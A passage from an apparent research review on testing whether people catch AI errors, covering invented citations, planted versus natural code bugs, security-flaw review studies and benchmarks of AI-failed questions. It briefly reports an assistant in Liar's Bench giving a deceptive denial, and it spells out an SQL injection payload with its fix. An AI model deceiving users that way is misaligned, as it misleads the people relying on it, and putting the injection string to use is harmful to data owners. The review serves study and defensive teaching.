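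The available evidence from students and librarians is informal. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes a class in which chemistry students looked up AI-generated references. Of those they could verify as authentic, only 58% were relevant to the essay topic. A reference can therefore be real and still be irrelevant, but the exercise doesn't show how many fakes the students would have caught if nobody had asked them to check. In the 2023 article *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, a university library staff member recalls that ChatGPT's references "tricked me for a good 10 minutes".

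In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds. The criteria included whether the sources existed and fitted the topic. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers. This suggests that fatigue or workload affects checking, so a citation test should require the same effort in every session.

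### Checking and knowing

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting an answer, verifying it, and relying on it, which studies often mix up. A person who flags an invented reference has usually both suspected it and checked it. A person who misses it, even one who knows the subject, may never have suspected it, may have suspected it but not bothered to search, or may have searched badly.

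Knowledge of the literature plays some part in spotting invented references. Someone who has read most of the work on a topic may be surprised by an unfamiliar title and look it up. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with non-existent references had last-named authors who had published between 27% and 73% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, depending on the collection of papers. This may be because less experienced researchers know the literature less well, but they may also use AI more, which would give them more invented references to catch.

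A simple model shows how much habit alone could matter. Suppose a person looks up a share *c* of the references in a test. They catch 95% of the invented ones they look up and 10% of those they only read:

detection rate = 0.95*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*)

If people look up 60% of the references, they catch 61% of the invented ones. A year later they know as much and search just as well, but they are used to trusting an AI and look up only 30%, so they catch about 36%.

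Calculating d′ corrects for general suspicion but not for a change in how often people look up references. Someone who looks up more references catches more fakes without flagging more real works. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5% in this example, d′ falls from about 1.9 to 1.3, as it would if people had become less able to spot fakes.

Researchers can separate a change in people's checking habits from a change in their ability to check by testing in two stages. In the first stage, participants review a document as they normally would, while software records which references they look up. In the second, the researcher tells them to look up every reference in a similar document. If heavy AI users catch fewer fake references than before in the first stage but just as many in the second, the decline comes from their habits rather than their ability.

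Neither stage does much to test knowledge of the subject. A researcher could test it by showing participants the relevant page of the cited source and asking whether it supports the claim. Participants would no longer have to decide whether to look up the source, and their answers would depend much more on how well they understood what they read.

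## Bugs and security flaws in code

Bugs are harder to find than invented citations, which a search for the title will usually expose. A programmer has to run the code, or read it and work out what it would do. Running it may not be enough, because a program can pass all its tests and still contain a serious flaw. But software engineers have planted errors in code since the 1970s, so they have unusually good evidence on whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones.

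### Estimating how many bugs remain

In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding, a way to estimate how many undiscovered bugs a program has. A manager plants a known number of bugs and gives the program to testers who don't know which bugs are planted. The manager then assumes that the testers found the same share of the real bugs as of the planted ones.

Suppose the manager plants 20 bugs, and the testers find 16 of them along with 40 real ones. They have found 80% of the planted bugs. If they have also found 80% of the real ones, then:

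real bugs in total = 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50

Ten real bugs would remain. But if the testers find real bugs only half as often as planted ones, they have found 40% of the real bugs, so the total is 40 ÷ 0.40 = 100 and 60 remain. The testers' results are the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell which total is right. The estimate can also be too high. If the planted bugs are harder to find and the testers have already found every real bug, the total is 40, not 50.

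In a study of skill loss, people's ability to find planted bugs has to decline along with their ability to find natural ones, though the two kinds don't need to be equally hard to find. If programmers who rely on AI become worse at following a program's logic but can still spot a misspelled variable, a test with planted misspellings will show no loss.

### Mutants and real faults

Planting bugs by hand is slow, and people disagree about which bugs are realistic. Software testing researchers therefore often use a tool to plant them. A "mutant" is a copy of a program with one small automatic change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a line. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests catches.

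*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults that engineers had planted by hand. The 38 real faults came from a European Space Agency program. Ten people had planted the others in seven much smaller programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. Because no program had both kinds of fault, the researchers made mutants of all eight programs as a common basis for comparison.

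Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each program. In the program Space, the tests caught mutants about as often as real faults, but in the smaller programs they caught hand-planted faults less often than mutants. The researchers conclude that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones, though this assumes that mutants are a fair basis for comparison across very different programs.

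*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger comparison, with 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, the researchers took the developers' existing tests and added one that exposed the fault. For 73% of the faults, the larger set also caught more mutants. Matching another 10% would have required a new or stronger kind of automatic change. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, for example because fixing the fault meant changing the algorithm.

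Just and colleagues also found that test sets that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults. But larger test sets catch more of both, so size alone can produce this correlation. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites later research on a large collection of programs in which the correlation was weak once the researchers controlled for the number of tests.

The kind of mutant matters too. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 144 real faults with 32,002 mutants made by 31 kinds of automatic change. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly linked mutant.

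*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) repeated the comparison with tests written by language models. Among sets of tests from the same model, the mutation score only weakly predicted how many real bugs a set would catch. The link was stronger across models. With three tests per set, the correlation between each model's average mutation score and its success at catching real bugs was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. With a normalised version of the score, the correlation fell to 0.35, which was not statistically significant.

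All of these studies measured automated tests, which run the code, but human reviewers mostly read it. If people resemble the models in this respect, planted bugs could separate strong reviewers from weak ones but would measure small differences poorly, such as the effect of a year of AI use on one person.

### Planted and natural bugs at OpenAI

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested people and AI models on planted and natural bugs. The OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, but how the researchers collected the bugs still matters for test design.

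The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for the AI critics and for themselves.

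The natural bugs came from ChatGPT's ordinary training, in which people rate its answers. The researchers chose programming answers for which a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience then reviewed code from both sets. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Other contractors, given a description of the bug, judged whether each review mentioned it. They didn't know who had written the reviews.

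ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and contractors preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews about 63% of the time, so the model's advantage over people depended heavily on the type of bug.

The natural bugs were easier for people to catch and less severe on average. But the natural set included only bugs that people had already caught, and contractors had designed the planted bugs to get past an AI critic, so this result doesn't show that planted bugs are generally harder to catch.

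The set leaves out natural errors that the raters missed, and there were probably many. The researchers had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors read its criticism and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any criticism to read, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

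The older studies of real faults have the same limitation, because they include only faults that people found. The faults in the space program were ones that people had corrected during testing or use. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. In Mills's method, such faults would come from the 40 real bugs that the testers found, not from the 10 or 60 that they missed.

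McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they had gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and lastly because the bugs were difficult. A short review may reflect limited effort more than limited skill. They also found that reviews that made more points were more likely to include the bug. The models reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did, so part of their lead in detection came with more false alarms.

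CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among them. Its performance relative to ordinary ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. People who take several tests with the same kinds of planted bug could also learn to overlook other kinds.

The researchers also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, a useful way to check whether editing had left obvious traces. Small models struggled, which suggests that reviewers couldn't rely on a superficial clue.

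The researchers also collected natural bugs without needing a person to catch them first. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times and used automated tests to sort the solutions into correct and incorrect ones. Contractors then saw one of each and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. Because exactly one solution in each pair was wrong, contractors couldn't score better just by being more suspicious. But this method works only for bugs that the automated tests can detect.

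### Code that works but isn't safe

Like the login page described earlier, the following Python function works in ordinary use but has a security flaw. It is supposed to return the invoices for an account number that a customer types in:

```python
def get_invoices(db, account):
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account = '" + account + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Account numbers contain only letters and digits. If a tester enters "A1042", the function returns the invoices for that account, or an empty list if the account doesn't exist. The function will pass every test that uses properly formed account numbers.

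The flaw is that a quotation mark in the customer's text ends the account number early, so the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. An attacker could enter `x' OR 'a'='a`, which changes the condition to:

```sql
WHERE account = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns everyone's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the database commands. The usual fix is to send the account number separately, so that the database treats it only as a value:

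```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account = ?", (account,))
```

AI systems introduce injection flaws into code without being asked to. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked seven models for code in areas where security matters. They exploited an injection flaw in one answer to extract every record in a test database, including a made-up credit card number.

McAleese and colleagues found a different flaw when they asked ChatGPT for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-private". A reviewer who tried one file inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated folder would have seen the right result both times.

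Newer models still make such errors. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 26 programming tasks that tend to produce security flaws. Two automated scanners found nothing wrong with 31% of the weakest model's answers and 54% of the best model's. Researchers should therefore be able to collect natural security flaws without much trouble, at least for tasks like these.

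It may be harder to find secure code to put beside the flawed code. Blain and Noiseux ran standard security tools on code with 90 flaws that they had used a mathematical solver to prove exploitable, and the tools missed 88. They found the flaws with an analyser from the company they run, and many involved a specific kind of arithmetic error. Even so, a researcher shouldn't treat code as secure just because a scanner found nothing. Otherwise, if a reviewer spots a real flaw that the scanner missed, the study will count it as a false alarm.

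### Telling reviewers what to look for

Two experiments tested how often people notice security flaws when they read code, and how much telling them to look for flaws helps. In both, the researchers planted the flaws in code they had written, so the results are about code review in general, not AI.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people, most of them software developers, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code given to 80 of them allowed SQL injection, and the code given to the other 66 failed to check a number that the user entered. Without such a check, for example, a request for minus five days off might add five days to the employee's allowance. Both versions also contained an ordinary logic bug that affected an unusual case.

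The reviewers didn't know the study was about security. After they finished their first review, the researchers told them the code contained a security flaw, without saying which kind, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared separate groups instead. Its 150 participants reviewed website registration code that had two security flaws. The code could write a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Of the participants, 33 got no special instructions, 41 learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security issues, and 76 learned this and also got a security checklist.

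| Planted bug | Found without a security prompt | Found with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Logic bug in an unusual case (2021) | 76 of 146 (52%) | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Password in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

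For 2021, the last column combines both reviews by the same people. For 2022, it shows the group with instructions but no checklist.

In the first review, people found SQL injection three times as often as the unchecked number, even though both flaws come from failing to check what a user enters. The researchers attribute this to SQL injection's well-known pattern, which appears in textbooks and popular culture. A reviewer can recognise SQL injection on sight, but has to think up a way to exploit the unchecked number. Someone who has stopped thinking about how people might misuse a program could still recognise SQL injection, so a test with only that flaw might not detect the decline in their reviewing.

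People who found the logic bug were not reliably more likely to find the security flaw. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a link, but a score on ordinary bugs is no substitute for a score on security flaws. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to find the security flaw. Practice may maintain the skill, but people who are good at reviewing may also be given more of it.

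After the warning in 2021, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that. Some of this gain may have come from the second look itself, because no group looked again without a warning. None of the people who looked again reported the logic bug, so the warning seems to have helped only with the kind of problem it mentioned.

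The 2022 experiment used separate groups, so it gives better evidence that the instruction itself helps. The paper describes instructed reviewers as "eight times more likely" to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12% without instructions and 54% in the three instructed groups combined, about four and a half times as high. Most people who opened the online experiment didn't finish it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in reviewing code.

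Neither checklist significantly improved detection over the instruction alone, although both included items that pointed to the two flaws. Reviewers with the 22-item checklist found the password in the log 46% of the time and the outdated protection 57% of the time. With the seven-item version, the figures were 46% and 68%.

The reviewers' explanations suggest that the two flaws tested different things. Among reviewers without instructions, those who missed the password in the log most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. Those who missed the outdated protection most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience, as did those who missed it despite the instruction. The reviewers gave these reasons after learning what the flaws were, so they may not have remembered their thinking accurately. But it makes sense that a reminder can direct attention to a log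 without teaching anyone which encryption methods are out of date.

A test for skill loss would give very different results depending on whether reviewers knew what to look for. Only 3% found the password in the log without instructions, which leaves almost no room to measure a decline. With instructions, 46% found it, so a decline could show. But a test with instructions can't show whether people have stopped thinking about security unprompted. Quiz questions about diagnosing errors, like those in the trial with 52 engineers, have the same limitation because they tell people there is an error. The two-stage test suggested for citations would measure both unprompted and instructed detection, with different code at each stage.

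Neither experiment included a version without security flaws, so neither provides a false-alarm rate. Instructed reviewers may have reported more imaginary problems as well as more real ones. But they had to identify the actual flaw in their comments, so general suspicion alone can't explain why they found so many more.

### Confidence in insecure code

The reviewers in these experiments checked someone else's code, but programmers who use an AI assistant also have to decide whether to trust code they requested themselves. Blain and Noiseux report that in a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant introduced significantly more security flaws than those without one, but were more confident in their code.

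This finding is about writing code, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. Some participants may have overlooked flaws in the assistant's suggestions, while others may have introduced flaws while changing the suggestions or combining them with their own code. Their confidence matters because people who think their code is secure have little reason to check it. The reviewers in the 2022 experiment found many more flaws when told to look for them, but a programmer working alone with an assistant may never get that reminder.

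*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 survey of developers in which 46% distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% trusted it. But someone can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular piece of code that seems to work. A study could ask reviewers how confident they are in each piece of code, which would help separate errors they never suspected from ones they had doubts about but didn't pursue.

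### Planted bugs and the bugs AI makes

The updated version of Gao and colleagues' survey covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 83% report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing. Stability bugs, such as poor error handling, slowness or hard-to-maintain code, appear in 59%, and syntax errors, which break the programming language's rules, appear in 48%.

These percentages count how many studies mention a type of bug, not how often AI systems make it, so a researcher can't use them to decide how many bugs of each type to include in a test. The survey also excludes studies that focus mainly on security.

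Gao and colleagues also describe an earlier poll of 34 software practitioners and researchers about bugs in AI-written code. The respondents found syntax errors the easiest to deal with and had more trouble diagnosing code in which the AI had misunderstood the task, made an unconfirmed assumption, or overlooked an unusual case. These harder bugs were also the most similar to developers' own, which fits Yamada's suggestion that human-like errors are harder to spot in translations. But the poll recorded opinions and didn't test how many bugs people could find.

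One example in the survey is a function that GPT-3.5 wrote to check whether the labels in a table are all lower case or all upper case. It works when every label is text but can crash when one is a number. A reviewer who considers only text labels will see nothing wrong.

Small planted changes are a poor substitute for an AI's misunderstandings. A mutant differs from a working program in one place, so a reviewer may notice that one line doesn't fit with the rest. When an AI has misunderstood the task, all the lines can fit together and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a shop wants a 10% discount on orders over £100, and the AI writes code that takes 10% off only the part above £100. A reviewer can find this bug only by comparing the code with what the shop asked for, so a test of whether people can spot such bugs has to show them the original request as well as the code.

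Copying bugs from human programmers may also give a test the wrong mix. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, used automated tools to compare more than 500,000 samples of code by people and by three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security flaws, such as passwords written directly into the program. The human code was more complex and had more problems that make code hard to maintain. A bug planted in simple AI code could therefore be easier to find than the same bug in a complicated human program. The models compared are no longer the newest, so the mix may have changed.

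Experts may also disagree about what counts as a natural bug. Gao and colleagues include a function written by ChatGPT that finds the most frequent piece of text within certain length limits. They list it as having a quality problem because it never uses the maximum length it receives. But the maximum doesn't affect the answer, because a longer piece of text can't occur more often than the shorter piece it begins with. A reviewer who leaves the function alone may have missed the unused limit or worked out that the function doesn't need it.

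## Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

Automated tests can find some of an AI's bugs before anyone notices them. Researchers can collect other natural errors similarly, by giving an AI a large set of questions with known answers and keeping the questions it gets wrong. They then don't need to invent errors, which the researchers in Pakistan did for their flawed medical advice. But this method also determines which questions people have to answer, which affects their scores.

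### People and models on the same questions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online and collected their answers to 3,957 questions from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They looked for benchmarks on which an AI model scored below 70%, because a near-perfect model leaves few errors to study.

FACTS contains factual questions, such as who directed a film. Diff-Aware has questions about bias and fairness, based on legislation and medical sources. In Liar's Bench, people judge whether an AI's last message in a conversation is deceptive. In SafeAgentBench, they decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse.

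Some people worked alone and others had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

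The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the model had got them right on its own. The percentages below for questions the models got right are derived from the study's overall results.

| Help | Model's own answer | Groups correct without help | Groups correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's list of answers | Wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet's list of answers | Right | about 76% | about 84% |
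| Gemini's smaller questions | Wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | Right | about 78% | about 89% |

Across all questions, accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. A researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that the help made little difference.

Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, a benchmark about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Both benchmarks have only two possible answers, so picking at random would have been right about half the time. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the question may have misled both people and Sonnet.

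### Differences between the benchmarks

Both kinds of help raised accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 percentage points, but Sonnet's list lowered it by 26.3 points on FACTS and by 6.2 on Liar's Bench. On FACTS, Sonnet had no web access when it wrote the lists, while some people working alone may have looked up the answers. The list could have lowered accuracy there simply because people used it instead of searching.

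Groups without help correctly rejected detailed but unsafe robot plans 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. People with help may therefore have become more willing to approve any plan, without becoming worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues caution that none of these comparisons shows cause and effect. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On SafeAgentBench, only 11 people worked without help, compared with 21 who had Sonnet's list and 43 who had Gemini's smaller questions. The 11 must have judged about 175 plans each on average, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of the 89.7%.

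### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed the questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. The model in the study, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

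Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, 36% of answers from people without AI amounted to "I don't know", compared with 6% from people who could consult it. In the second, which reused AI replies saved from the first, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

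| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having money at stake helped a little, but people with AI still did much worse than people without it. In the fifth experiment, these rates imply that people lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer. With no money at stake, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

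The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so the AI caused these differences. People with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Participants may have corrected the AI even less often than the table suggests. One of the three saved replies about the turtle is "green", which is correct under the researchers' answer key. Another saved reply describes the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* as wearing white with dark blue trim, and the answer in the key is "white". Copying every saved reply would score 6% on average, or 11% if the football reply counted as correct, and people with AI scored between 7% and 11% when no money was at stake.

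Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants couldn't easily tell that the advice was wrong. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to models like these had some reason to expect a good answer. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

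A study of skill loss couldn't measure error spotting by counting "I don't know" answers, because a person who notices that the AI is wrong might say "I don't know" or might give a better answer. A person who has never seen the film can't judge the advice, however skilled they are.

### Hard for the AI and hard for people

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong in the study by Shi and colleagues, people who had Sonnet's list answered 79.4% incorrectly, and groups without help answered 63.3% incorrectly. The list therefore accounts for at most 16 percentage points of the errors. A researcher who kept only these questions and tested only people with the list could wrongly conclude that the AI had misled them on four questions out of five.

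The questions Sonnet got wrong were also harder for people. Groups without help got about 76% right where Sonnet was right and 36.7% where it was wrong, although they had never seen its answers. An obscure fact or a misleading detail can cause both people and models to make mistakes, so selecting questions the model got wrong also selects many that people would get wrong anyway. If a study of skill loss used only those questions, people's initial scores could therefore be so low that there would be little room to measure a decline.

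The link between what models find hard and what people find hard varies with the questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues report in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that many of the examples their model got wrong were also difficult for people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had missed in all three attempts. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation on most datasets between what models find hard and human measures of difficulty, such as experts' ratings. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives one clear exception to the link, a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

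Researchers can deliberately look for questions that AI gets wrong and most people get right. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and at least three of four people solved it. People answered 90.8% of the remaining 136 original questions correctly. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same people's answers to choose the questions. A score that close to the maximum also leaves little room to measure differences between people, so a study of skill loss would need questions of medium difficulty, chosen with one group of trained people and checked with another.

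### When the answer key is wrong

Selecting questions that an AI seems to get wrong also selects questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose an AI correctly answers 90% of 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 20 of them. Among the 980 questions with a correct key, the AI makes 98 errors. Among the other 20, it gives about 18 right answers that the key marks as wrong. So about 18 of the 116 apparent errors (16%) are correct answers, although only 2% of the key is wrong. If a participant accepts one of those 18 answers, the study will wrongly count a missed error.

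Experience with benchmarks suggests that this is a serious problem. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 groups of related questions that had passed their test with people, because of ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used models to filter easy examples out of test sets. Human labellers had disagreed on a disproportionate share of the examples that remained.

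An example is an Attune question in the study by Shi and colleagues, which compares two chatbot replies about the harmful effects of music. The user had preferred the reply that ended by asking about a film they had watched. The researchers' version left out the earlier conversation, so the question about the film seemed unrelated. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the other reply, as did all six people who had help. They were all wrong according to the answer key, but they may have judged sensibly from what they could see.

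### Errors that belong to one model

Questions chosen because one model fails them are hardest for that model. Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 language models. Filtering with a stronger model made the questions harder for nearly all the models, especially those built on the same base as the filtering model. Likewise, Step 3.5 Flash regularly makes errors on the six film questions, while the newer models make far fewer.

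Such a set can also go out of date within months. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions in May and June 2026. In their November paper, the top five models answer between 96% and 98% correctly on a single attempt. High scores were partly to be expected, because a question was included if just one model failed it once in four attempts. But a researcher who wanted new errors from those five models would now get very few.

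Even the same model may not repeat its error. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model on a set of questions and later let people discuss them with it. They examined 72 conversations in which the person reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person may have had no error to catch.

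Saving the model's wrong answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues did after their first experiment, solves this problem. It also keeps the test the same when a newer model is released, but the saved errors gradually stop resembling those that people see at work.

### What the AI's own errors add

The advantage of this method is that an AI made the errors and wrote the wording and reasons that go with them. In one saved reply about the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the AI wrote that the character Monica drives an Alfa Romeo and that Monica Bellucci plays her. The actress is actually Paola Cortellesi. A researcher who planted an error about the car would probably have named the right actress, and might not have thought of a mistake that comes from a shared first name.

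An AI can also support a wrong judgment with a good argument. In one Liar's Bench conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders applied to their demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive, which matched the key. Sonnet's list included the argument that the denial was true, and two of the three people who saw the list accepted that argument.

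Errors the AI makes naturally can still come from questions few people would ask, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. If every answer is wrong, the study also can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often people flag correct answers as wrong.

Recchia and colleagues avoided the second problem by mixing right and wrong answers. Each of their 192 participants got four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language, and the model had originally been right on exactly three. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. They answered each question before and after talking to it, so the researchers also had each person's unaided answer.

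People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. They moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each person saw only one wrong answer, so the design can measure this ability for a group but hardly at all for an individual.

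## Repeated tests for skill loss

Recchia and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a single conversation with an AI. This measures how the AI affected those answers, but not how months of use affect a person's skill. To detect skill loss, a researcher has to test the same people at least twice, or compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. The closest studies tested people on fake news, programming questions and growths in the bowel rather than on AI errors.

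### Fake news over four weeks

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested 67 adults from the United States and Britain three times at two-week intervals. In each session, participants first judged two real and two fake news items on their own. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items without the AI.

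Each item was a picture with a headline. The fake ones were AI-generated, and one was a report of violent clashes in San Francisco over California's ban on same-sex marriage. The researchers drew 55 items at random from a public collection and dropped the six that their own AI misclassified, which left 49 for all three sessions. They picked new items at random for each session and don't describe matching them by difficulty. If each person's items were drawn from all 49 every time, differences in difficulty would mostly even out, but if each session had its own share of the 49, the fake items in week four could have been harder.

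Participants were on average 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the AI than before. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session.

The test at the start of each session is better evidence of lasting skill, because participants had not used the study's AI for two weeks. On this test, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness caused at least part of the steeper fall after the conversations.

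That steeper fall came almost entirely from the fake items. Over the four weeks, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and by about 3 on real ones, and the fall on real items was not significant. If participants had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more real items too. Suppose they caught 70% of the fakes at first and wrongly rejected 30% of the real items. A change of threshold that reduced the share of fakes they caught to 44% would also have reduced the share of real items they rejected to about 12%, raising accuracy on real items by 18 points. The results fit better with reduced sensitivity, meaning that participants became worse at telling fake items from real ones, though tiredness or boredom can also reduce sensitivity.

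The study can't rule out boredom, because no group judged the news for a month without the AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this, and Trattner makes the same objection. The results also cover only 67 of the 105 people who started, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks.

The AI may also have been unusually easy to rely on, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. Trattner (2026) proposes in *Verification Learning Theory* that people check an assistant less when it always seems right, and so learn less about judging for themselves. He has tested this only in simulations. If he is right, an AI that people know to be fallible might damage their skill less.

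### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial with 52 software engineers, compared two groups rather than testing the same people on two dates. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of the participants had used before. Everyone then took the same 14-question quiz without AI. The group that had worked with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower (p = 0.010).

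Both groups answered the same questions, so a harder set of questions can't explain the gap. A study of skill loss could use the same design by recruiting people who already have a skill, randomly giving some of them AI for several months, and then testing everyone on the same errors.

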